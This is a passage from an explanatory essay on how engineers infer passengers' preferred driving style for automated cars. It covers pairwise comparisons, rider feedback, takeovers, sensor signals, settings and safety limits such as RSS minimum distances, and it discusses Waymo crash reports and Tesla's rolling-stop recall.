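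The right weight must also be among those the engineer considers. If she had allowed only 0.4 and 2.0, each pair of contradictory answers would have favoured 0.4 by about four to one. She would have become almost certain that the right weight was 0.4, the one the passenger drives with, and the car would have followed one second behind the vehicle ahead. Most systems avoid this error by considering a continuous range of weights.

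Comparisons also don't show whether a passenger would accept either ride, so the engineer has to ask a different kind of question to learn that. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same answer from someone who enjoyed both rides and someone who wanted to get out of both.

Choosing questions actively can make the options even stranger. Katz and colleagues show a pair, chosen for its information gain, in which the car either crashes repeatedly into another car or leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer might reveal how a person weighs collisions against lane-keeping, but it is useless for deciding how much room to leave on an ordinary commute. They therefore used only trajectories that were the best available under some set of weights, as Basu and colleagues had done.

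Missing features are harder to correct for. Katz and colleagues began with four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, and a small neural network used the answers to learn one extra feature for each person. On 75 further questions, the extra feature made predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The smallest gain amounts to one or two questions, but the largest suggests that the original four features had left out something important to that person.

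A learned feature can still depend only on the network's inputs. In the basic version, these were the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car at a single moment. How hard the car brakes depends on how its speed changes over time, so the network could not have learned a feature for braking from these inputs.

The participants could not have felt the braking anyway, because Basu and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Katz and colleagues all showed driving on a screen, in simple simulators that conveyed no motion. Someone watching an animated car has little reason to tense up when it gets close to the car ahead, and has not given up control of anything. The weights from such a study describe a viewer's preferences, which may be no closer to a passenger's than a driver's are. All three groups also checked their results with more on-screen driving of the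 same kind, which would not reveal any difference between viewers and passengers.

Inconsistent answers have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause. If the man is merely careless, with a sharpness of 1 where the engineer assumes 5, his answers will make every pair look closer to a tie than it is. From many comparisons of 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, she would estimate a *w* of 0.68, and from comparisons of 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, 1.53. The true value lies between them, and the disagreement is a sign that her assumed sharpness is too high.

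Answers can also conflict because the passenger's wishes have changed during the ride. In her thesis, Basu gives the example of a passenger who wants the car to let another driver merge, becomes frustrated by that driver's behavior, and then wants to overtake. An ordinary model treats the second choice as a mistake. Basu instead links the questions so that the second comparison starts where the first ended. Her method learns two sets of weights and how people move between them. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the set-up of such an experiment, with five driving features and 10,000 candidate questions.

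In Basu's user study, most participants rated driving based on the learned weights highly, driving based on altered versions of those weights lower, and driving based on random weights lowest. But the two sets of weights did not differ significantly for individual users. The study therefore gives more support to the learned weights than to the idea that people switched between two styles.

### Preference training of large driving models

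The networks in recent self-driving systems have too many parameters for an engineer to keep a table of probabilities. Developers have instead borrowed a method used to train language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, people compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices (usually with the same logistic formula), and developers then train the main network to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

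*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used human feedback to train the path-generating model that appeared in the previous section under the paper's other title. The system, TrajHF, scored 93.95 on NavSim, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths automatically. That is a good result for driving quality, but the benchmark does not measure whether passengers liked the ride.

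Li and colleagues say they aim to match human driving preferences, a phrase that covers both how people like to drive and how they like to be driven. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes TrajHF as bringing paths closer to human driving style. If judges reward paths for looking like human driving, their feedback brings back an assumption it might have replaced, that passengers want a car to drive as people do.

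*DriveDPO* also objects that TrajHF does not explicitly consider safety, whereas Li and colleagues say that TrajHF maintains safety and feasibility constraints. *DriveDPO* is named after direct preference optimisation, which trains a network on pairs of outputs, one marked as better, without first learning a separate reward. In *DriveDPO*, the path marked as better is the safer one, so "preference" in the name of a training method need not refer to what passengers would prefer.

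The ratings in Waymo's dataset came from trained human raters, not passengers. Xu and colleagues selected only scenes of types that occur in less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. Waymo has released the ratings for the validation scenes, so other developers can train on them. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) uses 120 of these scenes to train controllers that set how strongly a driving model's reasoning influences its planned path, without changing the model itself.

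Developers compare systems by a rater feedback score, which averages results over eleven categories of scene. Two of the best published systems, FROST-Drive and SimWAM, score 7.856 and 7.84. They are practically equal by the raters' standards, but they could still feel quite different to ride in.

Outside raters are a sensible choice for some questions. They can compare a near miss with a collision without being in either, and can study a scene for longer than a passenger would have to react. They may also notice a cyclist that a passenger reading in the back seat missed. A trained rater is probably a better judge than the passenger of whether a path is safe or legal, but can only guess whether the passenger finds a one-second gap comfortable.

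Combining many people's answers creates a separate problem, even if all of them are passengers. Suppose half have a *w* of 0.4 and half a *w* of 2.0. If they choose between following gaps of one second and two, they will pick two seconds 53 per cent of the time. A single logistic model for the whole group would estimate a *w* of about 1.03, so the car would follow at 1.5 seconds, which is nobody's first choice. When one man divided his answers evenly, he was indifferent, but here the nearly even split comes from two groups that strongly disagree. The developers could record who gave each answer and estimate a separate weight for each person, with partial pooling for those who have answered only a few questions.

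How much this matters may depend on the feature. In Basu's study of linked questions, people's weights varied widely for keeping to the middle of the lane and away from the edge of the road, but were very similar for speed and for avoiding collisions. A shared weight for avoiding collisions may therefore be adequate. The agreement about speed is less convincing, because people watched a screen and could not feel how fast the car took a bend.

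Researchers could measure the difference between passengers and outside raters. One group would ride through pairs of drives in a moving simulator, another would watch the same pairs on video, and both would answer the same question after each pair. If both groups' answers gave similar weights, developers could keep using raters, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. If the passengers put more weight on closeness, a car trained on the raters' answers would leave too little room for the passengers' liking, however many ratings the developers collected.

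## What ratings, takeovers and settings reveal about preference

Comparing pairs of rides takes planning, and few people would do it every week in their own car. Ordinary trips produce evidence with much less effort, since a passenger may rate the ride, press a pedal, change a setting or ask the car to hurry, and sensors can record her pulse. Unlike recordings of her own driving, these signals come from her as a passenger, but each can also have causes that have little to do with driving style.

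### Scores after the ride and during it

A score at the end of a trip covers everything that happened on it. Suppose the commuter's car keeps the two-second gap she likes for 20 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 100, her discomfort is 10 except for ten seconds at 90, when the car brakes hard for a lorry, so her average is below 11. But people tend to judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its end, which psychologists call the peak-end rule. If her score is halfway between her average and her worst moment, it will be about 50.

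On another day the car follows at one second without any hard braking. Her discomfort stays at 30 throughout, and she rates the trip 30. An engineer who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that she prefers the shorter gap, although the scores may correctly reflect which trip she would rather repeat.

A rating collected during the ride can locate discomfort more precisely than a score given at the end, which helps separate discomfort with the braking from discomfort with the gap. *How the driver wants to be driven*, by Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues, describes a simulator study in which 40 people pressed a hand-held lever further the more uncomfortable they felt. The paper shows one driver's lever signal for three automated approaches to a traffic light. In one approach, the signal peaks as the car comes to a halt, where it also braked harder than in the other two.

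The researchers also interviewed the 40 participants about their comfort, and 35 mentioned safety distance, 31 braking, 22 speed and ten lane-keeping. These counts help an engineer decide which features to include in a reward function, but they don't measure how much weight each feature should get. Someone may mention braking because of one bad stop, even if she cares more about safety distance.

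People press the lever a moment after something bothers them, and someone absorbed in a book may forget about it. Beggiato and colleagues' study suggested that some people may also press it less readily than others, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid. Because the lever measures only discomfort, it cannot distinguish a passenger who is enjoying the ride from one who is bored.

### Takeovers and pedal presses

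A person in the driver's seat may brake while the car is driving because she finds it too aggressive, which is the obvious interpretation, or because she is afraid it has not seen a child. She may press the accelerator because the car seems too timid, but also because she is bored or always speeds up at a particular road sign.

For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues asked drivers to explain their interventions. Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but left the steering to the driver. After each intervention, the driver described in a voice note what they had done, why, and what they had wanted instead. The 17 people with usable data made 3,335 interventions in about 93 hours, or about one every 100 seconds.

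Drivers intervened for three kinds of reasons. Some interventions were necessary because the system could not handle the situation, such as a red light. Others corrected for mistakes in the car's map or sensor data. The largest group was adjustments to suit the driver's taste, such as pressing the accelerator because the car took a bend too slowly. People who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. Pedal presses therefore contain information about preference, but a car that learned from all of them would also learn from those prompted by red lights and map errors.

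People may leave the system alone without being satisfied with it. Of the 17 commuters, 13 agreed that they were satisfied with the system in the situations where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. Someone who mildly dislikes how the car is driving may not bother to press the pedal.

In this type of car, braking also takes more effort than accelerating, because the driver has to switch the system on again by hand after she brakes, whereas it resumes as soon as she releases the accelerator. People who want to go slightly slower therefore have more reason to tolerate the car's speed than people who want to go slightly faster, and an engineer who only counted pedal presses might overestimate how fast drivers want to go. The commuters were also still steering, so they could prepare for each bend in a way that a full passenger cannot.

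On real roads, most takeovers may have nothing to do with style. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars were controlling both speed and steering. They kept only the 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, and discarded the other 62 per cent, which were turns, lane changes, stops at lights and unclear cases. Sorting takeovers by the car's movement is easier than sorting them by motive. Mulhall, Lenné and colleagues found similar groups for two commercial systems, including braking, accelerating and evasive takeovers, but a braking takeover could still come from fear, taste or a red light.

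Wang and Zhou's results also show why a car should not simply copy what a driver does after taking over. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The driver was in control by then, but the approach had begun before the takeover and the driver was trying to end it. A system that treated those seconds as a demonstration would wrongly learn that the driver prefers to follow closely.

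Wang and Zhou then fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, and used it to simulate one second of human driving during the automated approach. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted. Many drivers therefore seem to take over when the car responds more weakly than a person would. An engineer cannot learn from this what gap drivers would like on a quiet road, where nothing alarms them enough to intervene.

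### A car that learns from the pedals

Schwager and colleagues later built a system that uses interventions to adjust the car's speed at particular places on a route. Because people react late, the algorithm first extends each pedal press backwards along the road, by at most three seconds, to cover the stretch that prompted it. Because they then overreact, it averages the driver's speed with the car's planned speed and smooths the result.

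If the car plans to take a bend at 60 km/h and the driver pushes it to 80, it will plan for about 70 next time. If she pushes it to 80 again, it will plan for 75. This limits the effect of an accidental press but also makes mistakes slow to undo. After an accidental press to 80, braking to 60 on the next trip would bring the plan down only to 65. Participants whose accidental presses the system had learned found them difficult and irritating to overwrite.

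The researchers tested the system in a moving simulator with 43 regular users of driver assistance. Each participant drove a short rural route several times with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 54.7 to 23.0 per cent, partly because of how interventions were counted. When a driver set the ordinary system 5 km/h faster, the researchers counted the whole time the offset was active as an intervention. The adaptive system remembered the offset, so the offset no longer counted as an intervention on the next drive. Remembering an offset is useful but involves no inference about what the driver wants. The share of time spent on pedal presses fell from 22.3 to 12.0 per cent, which is better evidence that the algorithm worked.

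Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so some participants may have intervened less with the adaptive one simply because they had got used to the route. The satisfaction scores also show the problem with overall ratings. Forty of the 43 participants rated the adaptive car's speeds higher, but only 34 rated the car higher overall. Several who preferred the ordinary system overall said they did so mainly because the adaptive one did not explain what it was doing. An engineer who saw only the overall scores might have changed the speeds instead of adding the dashboard message those drivers wanted.

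### Bodily signals

Sensors could detect dislike too mild to make a person press a pedal. Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, tested this in a simulator with 36 people, most of them in their early twenties. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, a glove that measured their grip, and sensors for heartbeat and sweating, while ultrasonic sensors measured how far their feet were from the pedals. Each participant took six automated drives through a city, in four styles from highly defensive to highly aggressive, and said after various events whether the car should drive more defensively, more aggressively or the same.

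Missing data reduced the sample to 28 people and 932 answers. In 660 of them, the participant wanted no change. In 202 the participant wanted a more defensive style, and in 70 a more aggressive one. A model trained on some participants predicted the answers of others with 76.0 per cent accuracy. Adding a step that first estimated the person's trust raised this to 77.2 per cent. (The paper's conclusion gives 79.9 per cent for the best model without explaining the difference.)

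That is only a modest improvement on always guessing "the same", which would have been right 71 per cent of the time. Accuracy understates what the model learned, though, because Zheng and colleagues trained it to give the two rarer answers as much weight as the common one. It scored between 0.73 and 0.87 on a measure of how well it separated each answer from the other two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the most useful information was the car's current style, the type of event and whether the person had taken over, none of which requires a body sensor.

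Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Participants had more bursts of sweating when they wanted a more defensive ride, but an argument on the phone can cause those too. When they wanted a more aggressive ride, they looked at the sky more and kept their foot closer to the brake, which an engineer could easily mistake for fear. Some of these patterns could be due to chance. The researchers made two comparisons for each of 89 measurements, and about nine of those 178 comparisons would be significant even if none of the differences were real.

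*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022) also reports that preferred style varies with trust and the situation, so a fast pulse would need a different interpretation at a pedestrian crossing than on an empty road.

### Settings, defaults and labels

A setting seems to be the most direct signal of preference, since the passenger chooses it herself. In *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023) let 11 people adjust an automated car from a touchscreen during two 15-minute drives in a moving simulator. Before setting off, participants could choose a preset called "Defensive", "Relaxed" or "Sport", with time gaps of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and all 11 chose "Relaxed".

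Participants chose a preset before taking a ride, so their choice is better evidence of how they responded to its name than of which gap they preferred. They had just filled in a questionnaire about their own driving, in which they scored much higher on relaxed driving (4.83) than on defensive (1.99) or sporty driving (1.64). Someone who thinks of herself as a relaxed driver may pick "Relaxed" whatever gap it stands for. "Relaxed" was also the middle option, which people often choose when they are unsure. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some participants the same three presets with the names swapped.

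Participants' next actions suggest that the label fitted them poorly. The table compares the presets with the average final settings on the more detailed of the two displays.

| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Average final setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap when following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Time gap at which overtaking begins | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Sideways acceleration (no unit given) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
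| Distance ahead before moving back in | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | 15 m |

Participants wanted to begin overtaking almost as early as the defensive car did, but with sideways acceleration as high as the sporty car's. No single position on a scale from defensive to aggressive describes that combination. An engineer who used the word "Relaxed" to set all the weights would have got at least two of the four settings wrong for the average participant.

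Participants changed the following gap four or five times each on average, and their final choices had a standard deviation of 0.38 seconds, so many did not show a default effect, in which people leave a setting where they found it. But the average gap stayed at the preset 1.6 seconds, and the preset may still have pulled their choices towards it. To test this, researchers would have to start half of the participants at one second and half at two, and see whether their final choices differed.

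Defaults probably matter more in everyday use than in laboratory studies, where people are invited to try out the controls. Suppose that the effort of finding the right menu takes away 0.3 points of reward. In the three-gap example, passengers with a *w* (the weight on closeness) of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 would prefer gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds respectively. If the car came set to 1.5 seconds, none of them would gain more than 0.1 points from a different gap, so all three would keep the same setting despite their different preferences.

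Even in the experiment, where people were asked to adjust the car, three of the 11 did not meet the researchers' definition of having settled on a combination of settings near the end of each drive. The 14 people in Shah and colleagues' later study adjusted the car until they liked it, so their final settings are easier to interpret.

### Requests in ordinary language

Passengers can also say what they want, often indirectly. *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios* 

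A 2026 paper describes a system that turns such requests into lane changes on a motorway. Its developers first tried many settings for the planner in Apollo, an open-source driving system. They grouped the settings by the lane changes they produced and ranked the groups as conservative, normal or aggressive. For each request, the system retrieves relevant examples from a prepared collection, and a language model uses them to choose one of the three styles.

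If a passenger says she is going to miss her flight, a system like this could infer that she wants more aggressive lane changes, even though she hasn't mentioned them. But it reduces every request to one of three styles that the developers defined in advance, so the commuter and her colleague would get the same "aggressive" lane change even if they meant different things. Her remark is also only about today's flight, and if the car also used it to update her long-term weights, it would still be hurrying next week.

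### Treating every signal as a choice

Scores, pedal presses, settings and remarks come in different forms, so an engineer needs a common way to turn them into weights. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating each signal as a choice from a set of alternatives, even if nobody presented the alternatives to the person. The engineer has to specify two things: what else the person could have done, and which ride each of those actions stands for. The probability of a signal then follows the same exponential formula as before:

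P(signal) = exp(β × reward of its ride) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the alternatives

Here β measures how consistently the person chooses the option she prefers. In a pairwise comparison the alternatives are the two rides, and in a demonstration they are all possible trajectories. When someone switches a robot off, the alternatives are switching it off and doing nothing, so the robot can infer that she would rather it stopped. Pressing the brake can be interpreted in much the same way.

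When a passenger makes a request, the alternatives are the other things she could have said. "Leave more room" is consistent with a gap of ten seconds, but someone who wanted that would probably have said "much more". According to research that Jeon and colleagues cite, people reward and punish a robot for how well it does compared with what they expected. A complaint therefore means that the passenger would have preferred the ride she expected. The same ride could get a higher score from someone who expected a worse one.

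Once every signal has a probability, the engineer can multiply the probabilities and update a single set of weights. The type of signal can also be informative. If a passenger stamps on the brake when she could have asked for more room, the problem was probably urgent.

Multiplying the signals' likelihoods is valid only if the signals are independent once the weights are known. One frightening stop can produce a brake press, a racing pulse, a complaint and a low score, and multiplying would count the same event four times. The signals must also reflect the same reward function, so an engineer still cannot simply combine recordings of a person's driving with that person's reactions as a passenger.

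### When the engineer assumes the wrong alternatives

Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit alternatives are risky because the engineer cannot observe them and may get them wrong. Suppose the man, whose *w* as a passenger is 1.0, is riding in a car set to follow at a gap of 1.5 seconds. Now and then a van cuts in and leaves a gap of only one second. He can let the car stay at one second for a while, or brake and drop back to two seconds. He dislikes both gaps equally, so in 20 such incidents he brakes ten times.

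The engineer's records contain the car's setting but not the vans, so she assumes that he was choosing between 1.5 seconds and 2 seconds. The table shows how often people with each weight would brake under the real and the assumed alternatives, and what she would conclude if she started by considering the three weights equally likely. It uses a sharpness of 5.

| *w* | Would brake: one second or two (real) | Would brake: 1.5 seconds or two (assumed) | Probability from the real alternatives | Probability from the assumed alternatives |
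|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 13% | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 27% | Over 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 62% | Under 0.01 | 0.86 |

Someone with a *w* of 1.0 would seldom brake just to widen a gap from 1.5 seconds to two, so the engineer concludes that the man's *w* is probably 2.0. The car then follows at two seconds, a gap he likes no better than the one the vans left him. More incidents would only make her more confident in her estimate.

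The opposite mistake is possible when he does nothing. If the car follows at one second and he leaves it alone, an engineer who assumes he could just as easily have chosen a gap of 1.5 or two seconds would raise the probability that his *w* is 0.4 from 0.33 to 0.73. But if he could get a longer gap only by switching the system off and driving himself, he may have put up with one second to avoid the trouble.

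Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations with small grid worlds, some wrong assumptions about the person's options did no harm on average. Results were worst when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person and also left out options the person did have. The average loss in these cases was about nine times that of the next-worst kind of error, and in one example the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

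The incidents with the vans are of this worst kind, because the engineer assumed the man could have had a gap of 1.5 seconds, which was never available, and left out the gap of one second. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many alternatives rather than too few, which would work here. If the engineer recorded the gap he actually ended up with each time and assumed he could have had any of the three, she would give the true weight a probability of 0.97.

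They also suggest that a robot could check its assumed alternatives with the person. A car could occasionally ask about a press of the brake, as Schwager and colleagues asked their commuters. Those commuters intervened about 20 times per drive, so asking every time would be a nuisance, but one question about the van would have been enough to correct the engineer's mistake.

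## Safety, law and other road users as limits on the passenger's preference

Even if the engineer knows exactly what gap a passenger wants, she still has to decide whether the car should keep it. Other road users did not choose the ride, and some of them bear part of its risk. This is a reason to question the third premise of the argument for copying the user, that the car should follow its passenger's trade-offs. A system that learns from passengers' judgements relies on the same premise.

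### The case for following the passenger

How softly a car brakes for a red light on an empty street matters to its passenger and to hardly anyone else, so nobody has a better claim to decide it. The law also lets people drive in many styles, and it would be odd to take that freedom away from someone because her car drives itself.

People may also stop using a car they dislike. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises. A reporter for Electrek (2026) describes using it less and less on ordinary roads, and he found no setting for a speed he was comfortable with.

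If an automated car drives more safely than a person would, other people are also safer when its user accepts the ride. There is some independent evidence that driverless cars are safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety removed duplicate and trivial reports from crash records before comparing them with human driving, according to its article *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the institute found roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes for Waymo's driverless taxis. That result does not carry over to a supervised system such as FSD.

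### People who did not choose the ride

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a Waymo in San Francisco that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian on a crossing, Marc Schreiber, had passed its front. A passenger might have been glad to save a second, but Schreiber was "taken off guard". Traffic laws exist partly to protect people in his position, and a passenger cannot waive that protection for them.

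The law limits the risks human drivers impose on others without requiring them all to drive as gently as possible. An automated car gives more reason for care, because one decision about its software can affect thousands of cars at once.

But gentler driving is sometimes worse for other people. If every car is five metres long, travels at 25 metres per second and keeps a gap of 1.5 seconds, a motorway lane carries about 2,120 cars an hour. With a two-second gap it carries about 1,640, or 23 per cent fewer. One passenger who wants the longer gap makes little difference, but if most passengers want it, they will delay many people on a busy road.

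The premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that passengers should choose among the ways of driving that are acceptable to everyone else. The engineer then needs a way to build that limit into the car.

### Penalties and hard limits

An engineer can discourage a way of driving by subtracting points from its reward, but a strong enough passenger preference can outweigh that penalty. If she sets a hard limit instead, the car excludes that way of driving before it compares any rewards, however strong the preference.

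In the three-gap example, the man as a passenger gives a one-second gap a reward of −1.00 and a 1.5-second gap −0.80. Suppose he is late for a flight and delay matters three times as much to him. The one-second gap stays at −1.00 because it has no delay cost, but the 1.5-second gap falls to −1.40. If the engineer subtracts 0.2 from the one-second gap for being too close, its reward is −1.20 and the car still chooses it.

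A penalty of 0.5 would be enough to keep the car at 1.5 seconds that morning. But if delay mattered five times as much as usual, 1.5 seconds would score −2.00 and one second −1.50, so the car would move up to one second again. A hard limit rules out one second, however late he is.

Hard limits have their own drawbacks. They treat a gap a centimetre too short the same as one ten metres too short, and two of them can conflict. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, gave Bindley the example of a delivery lorry stopped in the lane. A car should not cross a double yellow line to pass it, but it should not obstruct traffic either. If both rules were absolute, the car would have no permitted option, so the engineer has to rank them, and Waymo's cars now cross the line.

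Penalties work for harms that build up gradually, such as delay to the cars behind, but hard limits are better for risks that no passenger should be able to impose on others for her own convenience.

### Calculating a minimum distance

Following distance is a good candidate for a hard limit, because engineers can calculate how much room a car needs to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes such a limit as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers developed RSS at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, to express the legal duty to take reasonable care mathematically.

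Their formula imagines that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The minimum distance is the one that just prevents a collision:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, and *ρ* is the response time. During the response time, the car behind might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes at *B* at most. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

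Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2, *b* is 6 and *B* is 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the car behind covers 12.5 metres, plus 0.25 because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 26 metres per second and needs 56.33 metres to stop, while the car ahead needs 39.06 metres:

12.5 + 0.25 + 56.33 − 39.06 ≈ 30.0 metres

At this speed, 30 metres is a time gap of 1.2 seconds. The limit rules out the one-second gap in the three-gap example, and the car chooses between 1.5 and two seconds according to the passenger's preference. The minimum time gap rises with speed, to about 1.37 seconds at the commuter's 120 km/h. A car with this limit could not copy her one-second gap, but it could give her the two seconds she wants as a passenger.

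The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Minimum distance | Time gap | Gaps still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30.0 m | 1.20 s | 1.5 s and 2.0 s |
| Own braking of 7 instead of 6 | 22.0 m | 0.88 s | All three |
| Lead car brakes at up to 10 instead of 8 | 37.8 m | 1.51 s | 2.0 s |
| Response time of 1.0 s instead of 0.5 s | 47.7 m | 1.91 s | 2.0 s |
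| Lead car can stop instantly | 69.1 m | 2.76 s | None |

Whoever sets these numbers also decides how much the passenger can choose. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. They also warn against assuming the worst, because traffic could not flow normally if every car had to treat the one ahead as stationary.

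A minimum distance also needs a rule for when someone else breaks it. If a van pulls in 25 metres ahead at the same speed, it makes the gap too short. Under RSS, the car then has half a second to respond, after which it must brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder until the distance is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks the model with formal proofs, treats this response as an evasion manoeuvre. The car would need to slow by only about one metre per second, which takes less than a fifth of a second. The passenger would still feel a jolt, which the car could soften by reacting sooner.

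The guarantee covers only collisions with the car ahead, and only if the assumptions hold and the sensors measure correctly. Another driver can still hit the self-driving car from behind, and the car can brake for no good reason even if it always keeps a safe distance.

### When caution causes danger

Crash reports show that stopping can be dangerous, even though it looks like the safest choice on the scale from aggressive to defensive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published in April 2026, draws on the reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

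| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent one car onto a motorway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo was undamaged, so a safety metric that counted only its own collisions would have missed the crash.

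The 48 strikes from behind are limited evidence of excessive caution. In 24 of them, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, where any lawful driver would stop. Another 13 hit a moving Waymo and six hit one that was giving way, and driving style could have contributed to some of these. Understanding AI identifies only a couple that may have followed phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that is not there. The crash descriptions come from Waymo, and the review does not compare Waymo's share of rear-end crashes with that of human drivers.

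One of the four unclear cases raises the opposite concern, that the car may have been going too fast for the situation even though it was below the speed limit. A Waymo in Santa Monica braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school at drop-off time.

Unnecessary braking can also hurt the people inside the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that TechCrunch obtained US Occupational Safety and Health Administration records showing at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and its competitor Zoox in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, and one driver could not work for more than 150 days. Zoox's testers said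 their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

The records are incomplete and do not give the number of miles driven, so they cannot show how common such injuries are. They also come from test cars, whose software may be less polished than that of a public service. But they show that "defensive" can mean either cautious about obstacles or gentle to ride in. A car that is very cautious about obstacles may brake violently, whereas passengers in the experiments chose a gentle ride.

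How cautious a self-driving car should be depends on how bad an unnecessary stop is. If hitting a real obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, the car should brake when the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds about 1 per cent. If an engineer treated unnecessary stops as harmless, the car would brake for any chance of an obstacle, however small, to the detriment of its passengers and the drivers behind.

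Stopped self-driving cars can also delay emergency workers. Land Line reports that a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin in March 2026 and blocked responders on their way to a mass shooting, until a police officer moved it.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's rolling stop is a clear case of a regulator overriding a driving preference. From October 2020, some cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving could pass through junctions with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to detect no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road at the junction had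 to have a limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

According to InsideEVs, two of the three profiles that Tesla offered at the time, Average and Assertive, allowed rolling stops. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and remove the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries caused by the function, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

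Many people also make rolling stops when they drive. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she does so, but "only if it's safe". Tesla's software had conditions intended to apply the same limit, but they depended on what the car detected, and a full stop gives the car more time to notice a cyclist it has missed. According to the recall report, not stopping may increase the risk of a collision. There were no known crashes, but this is limited evidence of safety because only a limited group of users had access to the function.

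The recall made complete stops a requirement rather than a matter of preference, but it did not end the problem. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD because, according to Fortune (2023), they sometimes still failed to stop completely and sometimes did not follow speed limits.

### Speed profiles and the driver's responsibility

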